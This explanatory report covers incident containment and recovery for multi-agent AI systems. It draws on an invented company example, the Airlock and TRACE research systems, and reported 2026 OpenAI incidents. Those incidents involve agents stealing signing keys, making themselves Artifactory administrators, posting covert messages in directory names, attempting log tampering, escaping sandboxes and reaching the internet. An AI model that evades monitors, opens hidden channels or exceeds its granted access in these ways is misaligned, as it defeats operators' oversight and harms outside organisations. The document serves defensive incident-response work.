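Airlock can follow only the flows it records. Suppose that at 09:15 A2 creates a folder with the wrong sales total in its name, and B2 sees the name when it lists the workspace at 09:25. If the runtime records when agents open files but not when they list folders, the graph has no arrow from A2 to B2, so B2 looks clean and keeps its permission to act. B2 could send the wrong total to a supplier after Airlock has declared the incident contained.

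The July agents communicated this way. They also stored credentials and data in an account on another company's service. An operator would have no record of agents reading such an account unless all the agents' internet traffic went through the runtime. The key material that agents recovered from Artifactory's cache on 19 July was readable without logging in, so a log might record that it was read, but not necessarily by which run.

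A missing record is a bigger problem for selective containment than for a total shutdown. If the company stops only the runs that appear to be tainted, each arrow missing from the graph may leave an affected run free to act. Stopping all four agents would stop B2 too, even though the graph has no arrow to it.

Even with complete records, selective containment might not have helped much in July. Agents read the board by listing it, so one listing could put many agents' messages into a reader's context. Unless the agents declared which messages they had used, Airlock would have to treat all of them as used. One false claim, such as that the scorer read the agents' transcripts, could then taint almost every later reader. Stopping everything that depended on the claim would have meant stopping nearly the whole board.

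The prototype also could not have handled so many agents. It worked well with about ten agents on three machines. With 63, the coordinator fell behind, and records reached it up to about two minutes late. In 22 runs, Airlock never confirmed containment, and it prevented all faulty actions after the alert only once. It never falsely reported that it had contained the fault.

### When to stop everything

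Airlock's remaining assumption is that agents do not try to evade or attack it. That is hard to rely on in a case like OpenAI's, where agents obtained credentials for the sensors meant to detect them. Greenblatt (2026) also lists log tampering among the agents' tricks, though OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. But an operator can't be sure during an incident that the logs are intact, and an agent with administrator access might be able to alter the record that a trace depends on.

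Selective containment is therefore best suited to mistakes, such as a wrong figure, an outdated file or a corrupted booking, in a system whose records the operator trusts. If agents have found a channel the operator did not know about, or may have interfered with the controls, the operator should stop every run that could have used the channel, including runs that look clean. In the invented company, that would mean stopping all four agents, because all four can list the workspace.

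OpenAI widened its shutdown in stages. It had fully blocked ExploitGym by 20 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it. It is also developing tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. These would be quicker than tracing a fault, but they can miss agents outside the chosen group. For example, halting only agents running the research model would have missed the ones that recovered the key material on 19 July, which ran a different model.

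Even a total shutdown requires a complete list of what is running. After reporting on 23 July that it had shut down the whole model family, OpenAI found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

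## Restoring shared state and restarting work safely

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has written. If the invented company stops all four agents after the 09:30 alert, A2's draft still contains A1's wrong figures, and B1's list of discrepancies may still rely on that draft. A run that starts the next morning can open both. The company therefore has to repair its shared state, which includes more than the faulty sales file, before it restarts anything.

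### What has to be recovered

| What | Why stopping the agents is not enough | What recovery involves |
|---|---|---|
| files | the next run can open a wrong version | restore a good version and redo the work that used the bad one |
| caches | the system may supply a bad copy under a trusted name | empty the cache and refill it from the original source |
| memories | an agent may act on notes that no longer hold | check entries before an agent uses them |
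| accounts | an account that an agent created outlives its run | compare with an official list and delete the extras |
| credentials | a stolen password or key keeps working | replace it, along with any key that can issue new ones |
| outside effects | an email or payment has already reached somebody | correct, repay or notify |
| model weights | training may have rewarded the behaviour | withdraw or retrain the model |

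A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They matter here only if someone trained a model during the incident, as OpenAI did.

A bad cache entry can be hard to spot because it can have a trusted name. OpenAI reports that its agents got Artifactory to store their own content under the name of a trusted software image. OpenAI found no evidence that another run used the image, but a backup of that cache would have preserved the substitution. An operator also has to find every copy of a store. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents exchanged messages on a second copy of Artifactory on 17 June, so wiping one copy could have left messages on another.

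### OpenAI's clean-ups

On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy came online at 01:16 UTC the next day. New runs no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI blocked the requests that had let agents become administrators. These repairs seem to have worked against the methods the company knew about. Three attempts to reach the internet through the new copy failed that day.

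Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. By 16:01, when the rebuilt copy had been online for less than 63 hours, they were posting on a new message board.

On 13 July, agents stole a key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' access tokens. Whoever held the key could make new tokens that Artifactory would accept, so deleting accounts or cancelling old tokens would not have kept them out. On 19 July, agents running a different model recovered material from the cache that included an encrypted signing key, what they needed to decrypt it, and code for making tokens. The key still worked, so they became administrators again.

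The clean-up that began on 20 July went much further. In the first hours, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up. OpenAI began rebuilding the affected cluster of machines, its database and its storage. It cut research sandboxes off from Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. It also moved the saved versions of the research model's family into restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began replacing their keys.

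### Why the behaviour came back

The recurrences have at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different repair. Agents may have used material left over from an earlier incident, OpenAI may have left a channel open, or training may have taught the model to look for channels.

Leftover material explains the break-in of 19 July well, because OpenAI identified what the agents found and how they used it. It does not explain the board of 8 July well, because OpenAI had replaced the service by then and agents wrote their new messages in directory names instead of files.

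Both times, the agents needed an open channel to communicate. The repairs of early July had dealt with the break-in, but the rebuilt Artifactory still let agents post by creating directories without logging in, and its cache still let them read what others had left. The open channel does not explain why the agents tried to communicate.

Some evidence suggests that the research model learned in training to use improvised channels. OpenAI found that training had reinforced their use, the model's training overlapped with the earlier board, and the model found a new way to post after the rebuild. However, impossible tasks and a lot of time might have led a model without that history to the same cache. OpenAI could separate these causes by giving the same tasks, in the same sealed environment, to versions of the model saved before and after agents began using the board.

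An operator that uses another company's model usually cannot retrain it, but the operator can still delete leftover material and close the channel, then test for the tendency before restarting work.

### Rolling back, redoing and compensating

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to that copy. The company needs a checkpoint from before the fault, which may have occurred long before the alert. A copy of the workspace from 09:15 would contain both the faulty sales file and A2's draft. A copy from 08:55 would contain neither, but restoring the whole workspace from it would also delete everything B1 and B2 had correctly written since.

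Taser, a system that Goel and colleagues described in 2005, was designed to avoid this loss. It recorded what programs did to files, worked out which operations depended on an attack and reversed only those. This is difficult when a legitimate operation has built on a tainted one. If B1 adds wrong figures from A2's draft to a list that also contains correct invoice comparisons, the company should remove the figures and keep the comparisons.

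Retro, which Kim and colleagues presented in 2010, dealt with such mixtures by rolling back the affected files and processes, then rerunning the legitimate actions that had depended on them. It could skip any action whose inputs came out the same as before. In the company's case, B1's comparison would run again without the draft. If the new list matched the old one, any work B2 had based on it could stand.

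This shortcut works badly for agents because a language model can produce different text from the same input. A2's new draft will probably be worded differently even where the figures have not changed, so a system that looks for exact matches would rerun everything that had used the draft. If the new draft reached a different conclusion, the company could not tell from one rerun whether the corrected figures or chance had caused the difference. The agent might also open different files the second time. Repeated runs can vary a great deal, as Destefanis and Aste's did.

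The company can reduce the problem by rerunning as little as possible. It can keep the stored output of runs that the fault did not reach, recalculate totals with an ordinary program, and ask A2 to rewrite only the passages that used the wrong figures. It should then compare facts, such as totals and supplier names, instead of wording. It can also check that the output files it keeps have not changed. Zhan and colleagues make this easier in Airlock by deriving each version's identifier from its contents.

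Reruns can also repeat actions outside the system, as happened when LangGraph returned workflows to a saved state. The company should switch off emails and payments during a rerun, then compare what the agent tried to send with what it sent the first time.

Once an outside action has happened, the company usually has to compensate for it instead of reversing it. It can correct an email or ask a supplier to return an overpayment, but someone may already have acted on the original email. The owner of a stolen password can replace it, as Hugging Face had done with two credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them. Nobody can reliably recall a copy of private data, but the operator can at least tell the people affected. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity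 by its agents.

Compensating actions need permission too. If B1 has wrongly approved a payment, a person should decide how to recover the money, since B1 may still be relying on the same wrong figures.

### Checking memories before an agent uses them

An agent's memory store may contain both notes that are still accurate and notes that are not. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to sort them when an agent returns to work that others have changed while it was away.

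In the paper's main example, a travel-planning agent saves an itinerary with the Sunrise Hotel, a 9:00 train and an 8:00 pickup from the hotel, then leaves. While it is away, its teammates replace the Sunrise with the Riverside, and the train moves to 9:30. The itinerary was accurate when the agent saved it but is now out of date, and a search for travel plans would still find it.

TRACE first removes the old hotel and train time, because later records explicitly replace them. No record cancels the pickup at the Sunrise, but the family will no longer be there. To find such implicit changes, a language model scans for later events that might undermine an old memory. A second, stricter check then decides whether each event does. In one set of tests, the scan proposed 5,610 pairs of events and memories, and the second check accepted 385.

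A memory *m* is then eligible only if it passes four tests:

Eligible(m) = A(m) ∧ T(m) ∧ U(m) ∧ P(m)

The symbol ∧ means "and". A means that this agent, in its current role, has permission to use the memory. T means that the memory is still in force, U that it applies to the current task, and P that the system can trace it to a source. A memory can pass P and still be false. For example, the false claim on the July board that the scorer read transcripts could pass, because an investigator could trace it to the agents that posted it.

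TRACE also checks whether the eligible memories are enough for the agent to continue. One of its measures is coverage:

coverage = open obligations with all their required evidence ÷ all open obligations

The travel agent has two obligations. It needs the booking and the family's requirements to arrange the hotel, and it has both. It needs the requirements, the train time and a confirmed pickup to arrange the transfer, but the pickup is missing. Coverage is therefore 1/2, and TRACE withholds the memories. Depending on the operator's settings, the agent either waits or starts without them. Once a teammate confirms an 8:30 pickup from Riverside, coverage reaches 1 and TRACE releases the memories.

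The agent can also recover a private memory, but only if the shared record behind it was released. Without this rule, information that TRACE had rejected could return through the agent's private memories. Rejected memories may stay in an audit store, but the agent cannot use them.

Xiong and colleagues tested TRACE on three benchmarks. In Memora, later information explicitly replaces earlier facts. In the part of STALE they used, later events only imply that something has changed. In half the cases in ManBench-Return, the old answer is still correct but teammates promote a wrong one. In the other half, the task has changed. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-122B. MemTX is an earlier method that tracks changing facts.

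| Method | Memora accuracy | STALE accuracy | ManBench-Return accuracy | Valid information available (ManBench-Return) | Invalid information rejected (ManBench-Return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| restore all old memories | 65% | 6% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| start with none | 72% | 16% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| MemTX | 66% | 30% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| TRACE | 65% | 52% | 94% | 96% | 99% |

TRACE helped most when the changes were implicit. On STALE, it also beat the best simpler alternative with both Gemini 3 Flash (89% to 70%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (54% to 27%). It did not consistently help on Memora, where the memory system already had explicit replacements.

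The ManBench-Return results show that TRACE sorted memories well, but not that the agents needed them. With Qwen, an agent that started with no memories answered slightly more accurately. The results include only cases in which the agent had answered the original question correctly before leaving, so it could often answer it correctly again without memories. Agents that started with no memories also did well on Memora, mainly because the score rewards answers that leave out obsolete information.

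On a smaller set of 60 STALE cases, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per case, 2.3 times as many as the simpler methods. CUPMem, which updates the whole memory store as new information arrives, was correct 81% of the time, compared with 59% for TRACE, but used about four times as many tokens. TRACE's accuracy fell from 73% for agents that left early to 43% for those that left late, possibly because the late leavers had more earlier memories to check. Xiong and colleagues attribute the fall to longer absences, but every agent returned after the same total number of sessions, so those that left late had been away for less time.

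TRACE sometimes suppresses useful context. On ManBench-Return, it withheld valid information in about 4% of cases with Qwen and 7% with DeepSeek. When attached to four existing memory stores, it rejected more outdated information in every store, but the share of valid information available also fell, by up to three percentage points. The researchers recommend showing why TRACE rejected each memory and letting authorised users recover it. At the company, the finance manager could then restore a note of A2's that TRACE had wrongly withheld.

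TRACE also missed some changes. In one case, a person who had preferred familiar places began exploring new ones without a plan, but TRACE still let the agent rely on the old preference. More seriously for an incident like OpenAI's, TRACE relies on agents' identities and source records being genuine. Its tests do not show that it could resist forged evidence.

### When training has changed the model

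Deleting messages does not remove what a model learned while agents were using them. Restoring weights saved before the incident could, but it may be hard to tell which saved version is safe. OpenAI dates the first message on Artifactory to 12 May, although an agent had left a file there as early as 20 April. If the tendency to collaborate came from training with OpenAI's own collaboration tool, as the company believes, even a version from before April might have it. Instead of restoring an earlier version, OpenAI stopped using the research model, which it had never intended to release.

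A tendency may also pass to other models, because developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs. OpenAI is strengthening its filters for synthetic training data that could reinforce misconduct, and it plans to test internal models used to train others. It is also setting severity thresholds for misbehaviour during training, which would determine whether staff contain the behaviour immediately, correct it during the same run or correct it before the next one.

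### Recovering the company's two tasks

The invented company doesn't train its own models, so it can leave weights out of its recovery. Suppose it stopped all four agents at 09:31, after B1 had approved one payment. It could then recover in this order:

1. Copy all five folders, the logs and the agents' memories to a place that no agent can reach.
2. Revoke the credentials of all four runs and any others that the logs contain, and stop each pair of agents from reading the other pair's folders.
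3. Restore the last correct version of the sales file, or recalculate it from `sales-records`.
4. Recheck everything that used the faulty version, including A2's draft, B1's later work and the payment.
5. Release the work that neither the wrong figures nor an unauthorised read could have affected.
6. Reopen the permitted channels between A1 and A2 and between B1 and B2.
7. Restart the agents in stages, with a test after each stage.

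Copying the evidence comes first because the later steps change it, and some of it may already be disappearing. On 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, something deleted storage volumes that OpenAI's agents had created. The company has to revoke access before it restores the sales file, or a run that still has a working credential could overwrite the correct version.

The company should also keep temporary measures separate from permanent ones. In Airlock, an operator can lift a hold on a task or a message, but revoking a permission or credential is final. The company could therefore lift the holds on clean files in step 5 and issue new credentials when it restarts the agents.

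The table shows what happens to the audit, assuming the only reads across tasks were B2 opening A2's notes at 09:02 and B1 opening A2's faulty draft at 09:20.

| Work | Time | What it could have used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2's findings on supplier 7 | 08:50 | audit files only | survives |
| B1's list, first version | 09:15 | audit files only | survives |
| B1's list, second version | 09:25 | A2's faulty draft as well | a new run of B1 redoes it from the first version |
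| B2's findings on supplier 12 | 09:25 | A2's notes as well | manager decides |
| B1's approval of a payment | 09:26 | A2's faulty draft as well | manager checks it and recovers any overpayment |

A search for only the wrong figures would not flag B2's findings on supplier 12, but B2 had no permission to open A2's notes. The manager in charge of both tasks could read and approve the findings, or have a new run of B2 repeat the work from the audit's own files. Repeating the work is safer if the company wants the audit to be an independent check on the sales figures.

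### Conditions for restarting

The company should write down its tests before the first agent restarts, so that pressure to finish the report doesn't lower the standard. It could use these:

| What runs | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|
| no agents | old credentials fail, and neither pair's new credentials can list or open the other pair's folders |
| A1 and A2 on a copy of the workspace, with email off | totals match `sales-records`, and an agent that lacks a file asks the finance manager for it |
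| B1 and B2 on a copy, with payments off | an employee confirms a sample of discrepancies, and marked text planted in `sales-report` never reaches either agent |
| all four on the real workspace, with a person approving each outside action | the records show no reads across tasks for a week, and a practice stop halts every run within two minutes |

The operator can test for the learned tendency by asking for a missing file, since OpenAI's first board grew out of requests for missing files. The operator should also include impossible tasks to see whether agents report them or look for a way round.

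A small number of successful tests says little about rare behaviour. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit on the failure rate is about 14% for 20 runs and about 1% for 300. A 1% limit may be acceptable to a company with four agents, but among 20,000 agents a 1% rate would mean about 200 failures. That could be enough to start a new board, since OpenAI's first one began with a few stray notes.

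After the July incident, OpenAI said it would let models resume one workload at a time, with restrictions on their environment, network access and prompts, and with monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI had to restart work again in the autumn. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated across boundaries that should have isolated them. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses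 and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes building an "offline world" where agents can search stored web content but have no live internet access during training. This removes the most direct route to other companies' systems, but it doesn't by itself stop agents from communicating with one another. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that in one test, isolated agents exchanged information without a network connection or any files they could both write to. An operator that checks only files and network traffic could therefore miss a channel. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life, with sandboxes during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring during internal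 use.

The closest thing to a pass mark in the statement The Tribune quotes is that OpenAI found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". An environment could meet this standard even if agents could escape with some effort, or could escape easily but could not hide it from the monitors. The standard may be realistic for very capable agents, but it depends on the monitors working and on staff being able to stop a run in time.

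There is some reason to doubt the monitors. The Straits Times reports that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A stronger restart condition would require whoever found a weakness to try to exploit it again and fail before training resumed.
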